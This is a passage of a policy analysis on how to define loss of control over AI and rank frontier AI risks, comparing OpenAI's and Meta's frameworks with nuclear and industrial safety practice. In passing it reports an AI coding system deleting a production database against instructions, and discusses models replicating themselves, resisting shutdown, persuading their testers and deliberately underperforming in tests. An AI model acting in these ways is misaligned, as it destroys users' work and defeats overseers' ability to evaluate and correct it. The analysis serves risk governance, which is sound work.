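Definitions of loss of control differ on whether it has to be irreversible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares several. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which can be temporary. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, requires "no clear path to regaining control". In one incident, an AI coding system wiped a company's production database after the user had told it to make no changes. That could count as loss of control under the EU wording but not under the Safety Report's, because people regained control easily.

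Meta takes the stricter view and counts a failure as loss of control only if people cannot feasibly regain control. This definition excludes ordinary malfunctions. But officials could not apply it confidently until they knew recovery was infeasible, and an emergency plan has to start before then.

Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into three degrees, based on severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

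Persistence includes both the difficulty of preventing the AI system from taking further harmful actions and the difficulty of stopping the process it has already started. Shutting down a system that has released a virus, for example, solves only the first problem. Stix and colleagues compare interruption to stopping a row of falling dominoes without standing the fallen ones back up. Their measure therefore covers whether people can stop a process, but not whether they can restore what they have lost.

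The team reviewed 130 works to place real scenarios on the two scales, and found 40 scenarios of loss of control. Only 12 described the outcome in enough detail to estimate its economic cost. Four of those ended in human extinction. The team set the upper limit of deviation at about $1.4 billion, based on a US government threshold for a national-level event, and put the cost of extinction at $550 trillion.

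The results don't measure persistence separately, however, because the team used the same cost estimate for both scales, so every scenario gets equal scores for severity and persistence. Stix and colleagues argue that harms that take longer to stop tend to cost more, as with long power cuts, but they acknowledge that the two measures are not always equivalent. A $30 billion loss from a one-day failure would get the same persistence score as a $30 billion loss that nobody could stop for 20 years. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, so none falls in the deviation class either.

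The team also left out human disempowerment, in which people survive but lose power over their future, because its outcome is too uncertain to put a value on. If it lasted, it would be among the clearest cases of irreversible loss of control. A treaty that used these degrees would need a separate scale for persistence, such as the time and resources required to regain control. It would also need to describe permanent disempowerment in words.

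In its framework, Meta tries to act earlier by looking for the failure of two means of control: the ability to evaluate an AI system before deployment and the ability to monitor it in operation. Meta reasons that many of the final harms may be impossible to foresee, while people can identify and measure the loss of a control mechanism now.

### Why the chance to learn makes reversible choices more valuable

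Economists can quantify the advantage of a reversible choice. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that keeping other possibilities open can have extra value when the future is uncertain. According to Sunstein, Arrow and Fisher considered whether to log a virgin redwood forest or preserve it. An owner who preserves the forest can still log it next year, an option that logging it now would permanently remove. If new information may arrive in the meantime, preservation has an additional benefit, which economists call option value, or more precisely quasi-option value.

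The same reasoning applies to releasing an AI model. Suppose the release brings a benefit of 10 units in each of two periods. There is a 15% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case the second period brings a loss of 100 units instead of the benefit. If the developer waits, testers will find out by the start of the second period whether the model is safe.

| Choice | First period | Second period if safe (85%) | Second period if dangerous (15%) | Expected total |
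|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release irrevocably now | 10 | 10 | −100 | 3.5 |
| Wait, learn, then release only if safe | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Release now, recall if dangerous | 10 | 10 | 0 | 18.5 |

The total for irrevocable release is 10 + (0.85 × 10) − (0.15 × 100) = 3.5. Waiting gives up the first 10 but avoids the loss, so it is worth 0.85 × 10 = 8.5. A recallable release also gains the first 10, so it is worth 18.5, provided the danger becomes apparent in time and recalling the model prevents the loss. A company can withdraw a hosted model, but that would not help if someone had already used it to make and release a virus.

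Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, use a two-period model of this kind to show how ordinary cost-benefit analysis can go wrong. On current information, release in the second period has an expected value of 8.5 − 15 = −6.5. A planner who ignores the prospect of learning would therefore never release later and would value waiting at 0, so irrevocable release, at 3.5, looks better. Including the prospect of learning raises the value of waiting from 0 to 8.5, and that difference is the option value.

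If the AI model is safe, releasing it now and waiting bring the same benefit in the second period, so that benefit cancels out. Waiting is therefore better when the expected loss, which is the chance of danger multiplied by the loss, is greater than the benefit given up in the first period. Here the expected loss is 15 and the benefit given up is 10, so waiting is better. If the chance of danger were only 5%, the expected loss would be 5, and immediate release would be right even though nobody could reverse it. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher making the same point, that an action is not wrong merely because it is irreversible.

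### When waiting teaches nothing

Waiting loses its advantage if people can learn about the danger only by releasing the model. The developer is then left with the same 15% chance after waiting, and since release in the second period would have a negative expected value, the best decision is not to release. Waiting is therefore worth 0, which is less than the 3.5 from immediate, irrevocable release. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental cost-benefit analysis, states the general condition that delay has no benefit if it cannot resolve the uncertainty.

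Whether this limit applies to AI depends on how much testers can learn before release. Fisher and Hanemann argue that environmental research usually resolves uncertainty without the development going ahead, though an oil company may have to drill to find out whether a field is worth exploiting. AI falls between these cases. Testers can learn a good deal in the laboratory, but OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities.

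A small trial may provide the missing information. Fisher and Hanemann stress that the right choice depends on how much development people need in order to learn. Suppose that releasing the model to 1% of users revealed whether it was dangerous, and that both the benefits and the loss were 1% of their full size. The trial would yield 0.1 in the first period. Full release if the model was safe would then add an expected 8.5. Subtracting an expected loss of 0.15 leaves a total of 8.45, which is far better than releasing to everyone at once.

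For some capabilities, though, a trial on 1% of users carries nearly the full risk, since one user with a dangerous virus could start a pandemic. If the loss remained at 100, the trial would be worth 0.1 + 8.5 − 15 = −6.4. With the other figures unchanged, irrevocable release also has negative value once the worst-case loss exceeds about 123. The argument for releasing a model in order to learn is therefore weakest for the most severe harms.

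### The irreversible costs of restraint

Restraint can also have unrecoverable costs. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) identifies two kinds of irreversibility that have opposite implications for when to act. Environmental damage can be permanent, which favours acting early. But a power company that has installed equipment to clean its emissions cannot get the money back if the pollution proves harmless, which favours waiting to require it.

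In Pindyck's basic model, none of the policy's cost can be recovered. Uncertainty then raises the level of damage at which the policy becomes worthwhile to γ/(γ − 1) times the level an ordinary cost-benefit test requires, where γ is greater than 1 and falls as uncertainty grows. The required damage is 1.5 times the ordinary level when γ is 3 and 2 times when γ is 2, so more uncertainty is not always a reason to regulate sooner.

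For AI, this objection is most serious when a restriction delays a system that would save lives. If a system could help doctors save 10,000 people a year, a two-year delay would lead to 20,000 preventable deaths. Lifting the restriction later would not reverse those deaths, which are as permanent as any the system might cause.

Part of the reply is that the worked example already includes this cost. Waiting permanently gives up a benefit of 10 in the first period, but it is still the better choice because it avoids an expected loss of 15. If the first-period benefit were 20, irrevocable release would be worth 13.5 and waiting 8.5, so release would be better. Sunstein reaches a similar conclusion about climate policy. He finds irreversible losses on both sides and says the decision depends on how likely and how large they are.

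A government that mistakenly delays a safe medical AI system can later lift the restriction, which will help future patients but not those who died in the meantime. If it allows an irrevocable release that leads to extinction, nobody will be left to benefit from a correction. This is a reason to give extinction more weight than a temporary delay, but it is a weaker reason when the disaster is smaller and society could recover. The argument also depends on governments lifting restrictions that prove unnecessary, which is harder if a treaty requires many states to agree.

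A developer often has options between full release and delay. It could offer the medical system through its own servers, with checks on users, and hold back the weights while testing continues. Patients would get much of the benefit immediately, and the developer could still withdraw the system. The objection to delay is therefore strongest when a benefit requires an irrevocable release, for example because hospitals with poor internet connections need to run the model on their own machines.

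## Which worst case counts

Severity and irreversibility describe outcomes, so assessors have to choose an outcome before they can rate a capability. Severity-first ranking uses the worst outcome, and a sufficiently pessimistic assessor can link almost any capability to human extinction. For example, a translation system could garble a message between two nuclear powers during a crisis, leading one of them to launch its missiles. A system that writes advertisements could help elect a leader who starts a nuclear war.

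If assessors accepted stories in which translation software leads to extinction, that software would share the top tier with a system that can design viruses. Irreversibility could not separate the two, because extinction is permanent whatever causes it. An unbounded worst case, the worst outcome anyone can imagine, is therefore useless for ranking. A bounded worst case is the worst outcome left after a stated rule excludes some outcomes, and much of the ranking depends on that rule.

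### Bounds in nuclear safety and emergency planning

Nobody can build a reactor that survives every conceivable event, so nuclear engineers design for a fixed list of accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design-basis accident* defines these as accidents that a plant must withstand without losing what it needs to protect public health and safety. Examples in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accidents and Transients* include a break in the largest pipe connected to the reactor vessel and the sudden seizure of the largest pump that circulates water through the core.

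Designers do not plan fully for possible accidents that they judge too unlikely. Engineers still analyse these accidents to find out how much a design can withstand, as the NRC explains in *Beyond design-basis accidents*.

In March 2011 an event of this kind struck the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan. The plant's defences could withstand tsunami waves of up to 5.7 metres, but the waves that arrived were over 14 metres high, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in *The Great East Japan Earthquake Expert Mission* (2011). The water knocked out every power source except one emergency generator, and the fuel in three reactors overheated. The IAEA team described "cliff edge effects", in which a wave slightly above the limit can do far more harm than one slightly below it because flooded equipment tends to fail all at once. The plant's owner, TEPCO, already had higher estimates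 of tsunami height but took no interim measures, according to a later IAEA report quoted by International Business Times.

The British government's National Risk Register, a public list of possible emergencies, gives each risk a "reasonable worst-case scenario". Officials take the worst plausible version of the event after discounting highly unlikely variations, so that hospitals and councils can plan in proportion. In the 2017 edition, the scenario for a new infectious disease had up to 100 deaths, while the scenario for pandemic influenza had up to 750,000. COVID-19, a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

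Planning needs some limit, since Japan could not have built a wall against waves of any height. But these failures suggest that assessors should check what happens just past that limit. If a slightly more skilled attacker or a slightly more contagious virus would multiply the deaths a thousandfold, a worst case that stops just short of that point is misleading.

### OpenAI's criteria, one by one

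AI developers need a bound for the same reason. Google DeepMind (2025) says its safety framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity, which is possible only after someone has chosen the outcome to measure. The *Preparedness Framework* sets out OpenAI's explicit test for this. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Tracking means that OpenAI tests each major model for the capability and prepares safeguards.

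A risk is plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm. This definition excludes a bare claim that AI might somehow kill everyone, but it does not clearly exclude the translation story, which has a pathway of sorts from the garbled message to the launch.

A harm is measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for it. For biological weapons, OpenAI tests whether a model can give useful help at five stages, from the first idea to the weapon's release, including help with laboratory problems.

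A risk counts as severe only if at least one plausible threat model reaches OpenAI's bar for severe harm. The voice-cloning fraud in the earlier example would fall far short, at $20 billion in a record year.

A risk is net new if nobody could cause the outcome without advanced AI, using the tools of about 2021. This criterion excludes the translation story, since human interpreters could always garble a message. But OpenAI compares outcomes "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost", so a weapon that only a government laboratory could make in 2021 counts as new once a small group can make it. Almost any crime that AI makes much cheaper could also qualify. The fixed date keeps the baseline from rising as AI abilities become ordinary with each new model.

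OpenAI uses a later baseline, 2024, for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the first threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career assistant would. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI would already have been very close to the threshold in April 2025 if the baseline were 2021.

| Capability | OpenAI's decision in 2025 | Main reason |
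|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Tracked | Could help novices make known weapons and experts make new ones |
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Could automate attacks on well-defended targets |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | New risks could emerge faster than people can find and control them |
| Autonomous replication | Held for research | Threat model not mature enough |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Held for research | Nobody can study them fully without classified information |
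| Persuasion | Removed | Did not fit the criteria |

Autonomous replication is a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources. OpenAI counts it separately only if it leads to severe harm without a tracked capability, so a model that hacks its way onto new servers would fall under cybersecurity. The remaining category is narrow, which may be why its threat model looks underdeveloped. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's decision was clearly wrong, because new tests had just shown models coming close to replicating on their own.

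The decision is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's treatment of self-improvement. OpenAI gives no death toll for that category, doesn't describe step by step how it would lead to deaths, and says the consequences are hard to predict. But it can measure how much a model speeds up research, and it seems to have given more weight to ease of measurement than to a detailed pathway.

These choices matter in practice because a model can only cross a threshold that someone has set. In September 2026 a model called Astra became the first to reach OpenAI's highest threshold for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The company had said in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. The changes it described concern safeguards during training as well as at release, and it did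 not mention changing the five criteria.

### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion. Its highest level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest. Since 2025 OpenAI has relied instead on rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigating misuse after release. When it argued that society must supply many of the remedies, OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed.

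Mowshowitz concluded that only the "instantaneous or irremediable" test could explain the removal of persuasion, but thought persuasion might well meet that test. People who have been persuaded may not want to undo the result, and a model at the highest level could convince its own testers that it was harmless.

In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the change with a different explanation, suggesting that persuasion is difficult to test before release and is a vaguer, more ambivalent risk than a weapons attack. For example, researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories, but the same skill could presumably talk people into them.

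That experiment also shows that researchers can measure persuasion by asking people what they believe before and after a conversation. But researchers can't yet say what score would let someone overturn an election or keep a dictator in power, and OpenAI requires tests that closely track the severe harm itself.

Other experts told Goldman and Kahn that the removal was a mistake. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, said it ignored context, because persuasion may be an existential danger to children or people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, pointed to the growing persuasive power of language models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally that companies might drop risks from their guidelines just as AI systems came close to posing them.

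OpenAI brought persuasion back as a risk category in May 2026, now called harmful manipulation, because its *Frontier Governance Framework* has to meet European requirements that cover it. OpenAI says it estimates severity and probability for the other three risk categories, but for manipulation it prefers to monitor use after release. It has published no worst case for manipulation.

Monitoring may be enough for ordinary propaganda, which investigators can find and expose. It would work poorly against a model that could convince almost anyone of almost anything, because the model could convince the investigators too. OpenAI made its research list for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but that nobody can yet measure rigorously, and persuasion would have fitted there.

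### Meta's method: start from the catastrophe

OpenAI starts with an area of capability and looks for the harm it could do. Meta's staff and outside experts instead start by listing the catastrophic outcomes they want to prevent. They then write threat scenarios that could lead to each outcome, work out which capabilities each scenario needs, and test whether a model could contribute substantially.

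One listed outcome is that highly skilled people develop a biological weapon with new properties. In the scenario, a group with extensive resources uses AI to speed up its work. The enabling capabilities include doctoral-level knowledge of the relevant specialism and skill with biological design software.

Meta's criteria resemble OpenAI's but have no separate test for "measurable". An outcome counts as plausible only if Meta can simulate at least one scenario for it, which has much the same effect. The current list has three outcomes in cybersecurity, three in chemistry and biology, and two in loss of control. Meta divides the chemical and biological outcomes partly by the attacker's skill, with less skilled people obtaining known medium-impact weapons and skilled groups obtaining known high-impact weapons or developing new ones.

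Meta argues that catastrophic outcomes change more slowly than the capabilities of any particular model. If so, treaty drafters could agree on the outcomes once and update the list of capabilities as technology changed. Starting from outcomes also makes capabilities simpler to rank, because each takes its severity from the outcome it leads to.

Working backwards alone can still put ordinary skills in the top tier. Meta's list of enabling capabilities includes summarising scientific information for non-experts, which students use for homework. Meta avoids restricting every model that can do this by testing whether the model would contribute substantially to a whole scenario. A treaty that copied the list without this test would bring back the problem of the unbounded worst case.

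### One biology model, several worst cases

Suppose an AI model assists biological research, like the laboratory system compared earlier with voice cloning. Assessors could link it to very different outcomes. In the invented figures below, deaths equal the number of people infected multiplied by the share who die.

| Scenario | People infected | Share who die | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild: a researcher follows bad advice and catches a treatable infection | 1 | 0% | 0 |
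| A novice releases a known agent that does not spread between people | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| A skilled group releases a new virus, and a vaccine arrives in time | 80 million | 1% | 800,000 |
| Plausible worst case: the same virus, but the vaccine comes too late | 800 million | 1% | 8 million |
| Unbounded: a virus infects everyone and kills everyone | 8 billion | 100% | 8 billion |

The worst-case harm depends heavily on the assumed attacker. Replacing the novice with a skilled group raises the deaths from 100 to at least 800,000. The relevant attacker is the most capable one who still needs the model's help. A large government laboratory might make the virus without AI, in which case the harm would not be net new.

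The worst case depends on which safeguards are assumed to work. If the model's refusals always worked, it would give attackers no help and only the mild case would remain, but if someone stole the weights and removed the refusals, every scenario would be possible again. OpenAI measures capabilities on versions of its models that almost never refuse, and Meta usually tests its models before adding safety measures. Both practices suit a ranking by severity, because refusals mainly affect how likely the harm is.

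Society's defences are harder to account for. A vaccine that arrives in time cuts the deaths from 8 million to 800,000, which moves the outcome from level 5 to level 4 on the MIT scale. Better vaccine factories could therefore change the capability's tier even if the AI model stayed the same. Assessors could count the defences that exist when they decide and review the listing later. Counting defences that governments had only promised would understate the harm.

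Moving from the plausible to the unbounded worst case multiplies the deaths by 1,000. In the unbounded case, the virus would have to reach every isolated community, kill everyone it infected and spread past every quarantine. No known disease has done all three, so an assessor who puts extinction in this row should have to explain how a virus could do so.

### Does plausibility let likelihood back in?

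Ranking by severity was partly meant to avoid estimating the probability of events that have never happened. A plausibility filter seems to make those estimates necessary again. The NRC used to define plausible accidents as events that "meet a probability test", and British officials openly discount very unlikely variations.

OpenAI and Meta ask for a causal pathway but set no minimum probability. A pathway can be clear at every step and still be extremely unlikely. If it has six steps, and each has a 1 in 10 chance once the previous steps have happened, its overall probability is one in a million. Assessors who reject such a pathway as implausible are judging its likelihood. If they accept every pathway like this, the worst case is almost unbounded again.

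Asking for a detailed pathway can also mislead people about how likely a harm is. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that people rated a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake as more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America from any cause. The first event is a special case of the second, so it cannot be more likely. Vivid detail may likewise make an AI disaster seem plausible, while a vaguer but more probable danger is dismissed.

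Likelihood also appears in OpenAI's lower biology threshold, which covers models that help novices make known weapons. OpenAI describes the harm there as a higher "likelihood and frequency" of attacks. For the higher threshold, where a model could help an expert make something new, it focuses on severity and describes millions of deaths.

A plausibility filter uses likelihood, but it needs much less precision than a calculation of expected harm. Suppose the minimum is an annual chance of 1 in 1,000,000, and experts' estimates for a pandemic scenario range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. Expected harm varies by a factor of 100 across that range, but the scenario passes the filter at either end. The experts' disagreement would affect the result only if some of their estimates fell below the minimum.

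This defence works best when the minimum probability is explicit. If drafters write only "plausible", each assessor can set an unstated minimum, and a company that would have to pay for safeguards has a reason to set it high. A rough number would be easier to challenge, even if nobody could calculate the odds exactly.

### Does measurability exclude the least understood dangers?

OpenAI does not track nuclear weapons, even though they are among the most destructive things people have made. This is partly because proper tests would need classified information, and also because a would-be bomb maker needs fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot cannot supply. Autonomous replication has no such physical barrier, but OpenAI left it out because the threat model was immature.

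OpenAI's 2023 framework also included a process for finding "unknown unknowns", kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. Mowshowitz criticised the company for dropping this as an explicit category. He argued that planning to revise the framework once a new danger becomes known is no substitute for preparing beforehand, and that defending only against attacks one can describe in detail is bound to fail.

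The argument for measurability is that people must be able to tell when a duty applies. If two teams of testers cannot agree whether a model has a capability, a government could use the rule against any company it disliked, and a company could always deny that the rule applied. Unknown dangers make this problem worse because any new model might have one, and putting every new model in the top tier would again fail to distinguish between them.

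A danger that is hard to measure can still be taken into account. When OpenAI's tests cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold in a tracked category, the company has sometimes treated the model as having crossed it. But when it cannot test for a whole category, it leaves the category untracked. Uncertainty about a threshold therefore leads to more caution, while being unable to test a category leads to less, even though OpenAI knows less about the danger in that case.

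OpenAI's research list makes this contrast less sharp. OpenAI commits to developing threat models and tests for the capabilities on the list, and some findings lead to extra precautions. For instance, if a model deliberately underperforms in tests, OpenAI may use a cautious upper estimate of its real ability. A treaty could use such a list to require states to study a danger before anyone can measure it well enough to justify a ban.

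Meta's tests for failed means of control, described earlier, are another way to act before anyone understands the final harm. Meta also allows for new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity it cannot "adequately characterize or bound". If a model would uniquely enable such a risk and Meta cannot mitigate it in the planned release, the model goes in the highest tier. Meta still has to notice the risk first, and it acknowledges that it may not have anticipated every threat scenario.

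## Ranking rules that use likelihood and rules that do not

Once assessors have a worst case for each capability, they need a rule for ranking those cases. Some rules use only the size of the harm, and others multiply the size by the likelihood. Industrial safety regulators use an adjustable rule that can come close to either.

### Four rules

Under the expected-harm rule, a capability's score is the sum of p × n over all its possible outcomes, where p is the yearly chance of an outcome and n is the number of deaths it would cause.

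Strict severity-first order uses only the deaths in the plausible worst case, with likelihood as a tie-breaker and no minimum.

Under severity-first order above a minimum probability, assessors first discard every outcome whose yearly chance is below a fixed figure, such as 1 in a million. They then rank each capability by its worst remaining outcome.

The frequency–fatality curve, or F–N curve, comes from industrial safety. For each number of deaths n, it gives the yearly chance F(n) of an accident that kills at least n people. A regulator draws a limit line on the same graph, and a plant passes if its curve stays below the line. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives a general formula for the line, which can be written as

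F(n) ≤ K / n^α

K is the highest yearly chance the regulator allows for an accident with at least one death. The exponent α is the steepness of the line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and it sets how much extra weight large accidents get. An accident with ten times as many deaths has to be ten times as rare if α is 1, and a hundred times as rare if α is 2.

A limit line only gives a pass or a fail, but assessors can also rank capabilities by how far they exceed it. For a capability with a single outcome, the excess is proportional to p × n^α, where α is the slope of the line. A slope of 1 gives the same ranking as expected harm. A slope of 0 ranks by likelihood alone, and a very steep slope comes close to a strict severity-first ranking.

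### Three capabilities under each rule

Suppose capability A has a 1-in-10 chance each year of leading to 200 deaths, capability B a 1-in-10,000 chance of leading to 100,000 deaths, and capability C a 1-in-a-billion chance of leading to the deaths of all 8 billion people. The table gives each capability's score and the resulting order, from strictest tier to lightest.

| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
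|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm (p × n) | 20 | 10 | 8 | A, B, C |
| Strict severity-first (n) | 200 | 100,000 | 8 billion | C, B, A |
| Severity-first, minimum chance of 1 in a million | 200 | 100,000 | Removed | B, A |
| F–N line with slope 1 (p × n) | 20 | 10 | 8 | A, B, C |
| F–N line with slope 2 (p × n²) | 4,000 | 1 million | 64 billion | C, B, A |

Expected harm ranks A first. C would kill 40 million times as many people as A but is 100 million times less likely, so A's expected harm is only 2.5 times C's. Strict severity-first order reverses the ranking because it uses only the number of deaths. The minimum probability removes C, which has no less severe outcome to rank instead, so B moves to the top.

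Weighting by the square of deaths, a slope of 2, gives the same order as strict severity, but a much smaller slope would too. C overtakes B at a slope of about 1.02 and A at about 1.05, and B overtakes A at about 1.11. When expected harms are this close, a slight extra weight on large accidents reverses the order.

### Regulators disagree about the slope

Dutch authorities use a slope of 2 and a K of 1 in 1,000 when they assess chemical plants and similar sites. An accident with 10 or more deaths may therefore happen at a given site at most once in 100,000 years on average, and one with 100 or more deaths at most once in 10 million years. TU Delft describes this slope as risk averse and traces it to public aversion to large disasters, since people may mind 1,000 deaths in one explosion more than 1,000 deaths in separate car crashes. Authorities may approve a site that exceeds these limits,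 but they have to give reasons.

Dutch flood engineers have proposed another way to give large disasters extra weight. They add three standard deviations of the yearly death toll to its expected value, which raises the score of a hazard that usually kills nobody but occasionally kills many people. On this measure A scores 200, B about 3,000 and C about 759,000, so the order is again C, B, A.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), by contrast, moved away from giving large accidents explicit extra weight. In its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, HSE told its inspectors that research had questioned such weighting and that it preferred them to use expected deaths. It also read its own published limit as a point on a line with slope 1.

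Germany did not use accident frequencies, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*. Officials chose reference accidents under explicit rules and required a safe distance between the plant and its neighbours. They left out anything larger than the reference accident, such as the collapse of a whole tank. This is close to severity-first ranking with a bounded worst case, and it shows that a regulator can run such a system without estimating probabilities. The results then depend mostly on the choice of reference accident.

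Regulators that set numerical limits disagree widely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. These industries have decades of accident records, so missing data alone can't explain the hundred-thousandfold spread. States negotiating an AI treaty would probably disagree at least as much about where to set the limit.

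### When nobody knows C's probability

Nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction precisely enough to justify a figure of 1 in a billion. If experts' estimates for C ran from 1 in a trillion to 1 in a million, its expected deaths would range from 0.008 a year, far fewer than A's or B's, to 8,000 a year, 400 times A's. C overtakes B once its chance is above 1 in 800 million and A once it is above 1 in 400 million, and no test of an AI system could distinguish between those two probabilities.

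| C's yearly chance | Expected deaths | Expected harm | Strict severity-first | Severity-first, minimum of 1 in a million | F–N slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 0.008 | A, B, C | C, B, A | B, A | C, B, A |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | A, B, C | C, B, A | B, A | C, B, A |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | C, A, B | C, B, A | C, B, A | C, B, A |

The strict severity-first ranking stays the same across the whole range because it doesn't use the likelihood estimate. The slope-2 ranking uses the estimate, but would place C below B only if C's probability were less than about 1 in 64 trillion. Under the minimum-probability rule, C ranks first if its probability is above 1 in a million and is excluded if it is below that.

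When experts disagree, assessors who rank by expected harm can still reach an answer by averaging the estimates. The ranking then depends almost entirely on how much weight they give the highest estimate. For example, if they give 99% of the weight to an estimate of 1 in a trillion and 1% to an estimate of 1 in a million, the average is about 1 in 100 million. That is 80 expected deaths a year, enough to rank C first.

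Whether a danger meets a minimum probability also depends on how assessors divide up the dangers. If a disaster could happen in four separate ways, each with a chance of 1 in 2 million a year, each one falls below a minimum of 1 in a million, although together they have a chance of about 1 in 500,000. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar problem in rocket launches, where US regulators replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The time period also matters, since a chance of 1 in 2 million a year is about 1 in 20,000 over a century.

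### Risk matrices and how they can mislead

Many organisations avoid exact probabilities by using a risk matrix, a grid with categories of likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Assessors choose a row and a column, and the cell where they meet gives a rating such as low, medium or high. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts this format, so a company may report a risk as "unlikely" with "high" impact and give no numbers.

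Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that risk matrices can rank hazards in the wrong order. Typical matrices could correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They did worst when severe hazards were rare and mild ones common, which is the usual pattern because people work hardest to prevent severe accidents.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, retell Cox's demonstration, which uses a two-by-two grid. A hazard rates low if both its frequency and its severity are low, medium if only one is high, and high if both are. Suppose both scales switch from low to high at 0.5, and every hazard's frequency is 0.75 minus its severity.

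| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | Rating | Frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and mild | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| In between | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| Rare and severe | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

The hazard rated low has more than twice the expected harm of the other two. Its likelihood and severity are both near the top of the low range, while each of the others combines one high value with one very small value. With these figures, every medium hazard has a lower expected harm than every low one, so a manager who always dealt with the higher-rated hazard first would be wrong every time, which is worse than the 50% error rate expected from tossing a coin.

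In Cox's other example, one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, calculates that the first machine loses 52.5 pounds a week. But under a US military standard, both leaks arguably get the top frequency rating, and the first gets a lower severity rating, so it ranks lower despite losing five times as much fuel. Krisper concludes that engineers should give up matrices and estimate risks with numbers.

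Vatanpour and colleagues are less critical of risk matrices than Cox, because they tried one on real data. They plotted 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996, and found the negative relationship that Cox had warned about, but the matrix put no real infection in the wrong category relative to another. They reproduced Cox's error only after adding invented infections that fitted the same trend. However, risks within the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000. They advise officials to use a matrix to inform a decision, but not to rely on it alone.

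For the most extreme AI risks, wide categories are a bigger problem than reversed rankings. On the MIT scale described earlier, A and B would both have severity level 4, although B kills 500 times as many people. If the lowest likelihood category were "1 in a million or less", C would stay in the same cell anywhere from 0.008 to 8,000 expected deaths. A matrix would hide the disagreement about C, and whoever rated that cell would already have decided C's tier.

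### The Oxford case for tiers based on expected harm

In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss how to sort AI systems into tiers. The resulting memo, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), favours tiers based on expected harm wherever it can be estimated. A tier would correspond to an "X% chance of Y harm". In its illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable.

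They mainly argue that a capability test shows only that a system could help cause harm. A risk estimate also includes how many people would misuse the system, how skilled they are and how well the safeguards work. Developers could also use it to compare precautions. If a new filter cost $500,000 and made a model 10% less likely to give dangerous help, the developer could ask whether another measure would reduce the risk more for the same money. The public could also see how much risk it was being asked to accept.

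Caputo and colleagues think this method suits cybersecurity best. Companies already report attacks, which gives a baseline. Unlike with biological weapons, small harms should also come first and give warning of large ones, because AI systems will probably break into weak networks before strong ones.

According to the memo, the method doesn't yet work for every risk. The severity of loss of control "seems difficult to estimate given the variance of potential outcomes", and damage to rights or to public knowledge may never be quantifiable. For such risks, the group would describe a few representative scenarios and put a system in the top tier if one of them could fully occur. If that proved impossible, they would base tiers on capabilities alone.

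They find the severity of loss of control hard to estimate here, which is a problem for severity-first ranking as well. But expected harm requires a probability for every outcome, from a brief malfunction to extinction, while severity-first ranking requires only the worst outcome that passes the plausibility test. A wide range of outcomes is therefore much less of a problem for severity-first ranking, provided assessors can agree on the worst plausible outcome.

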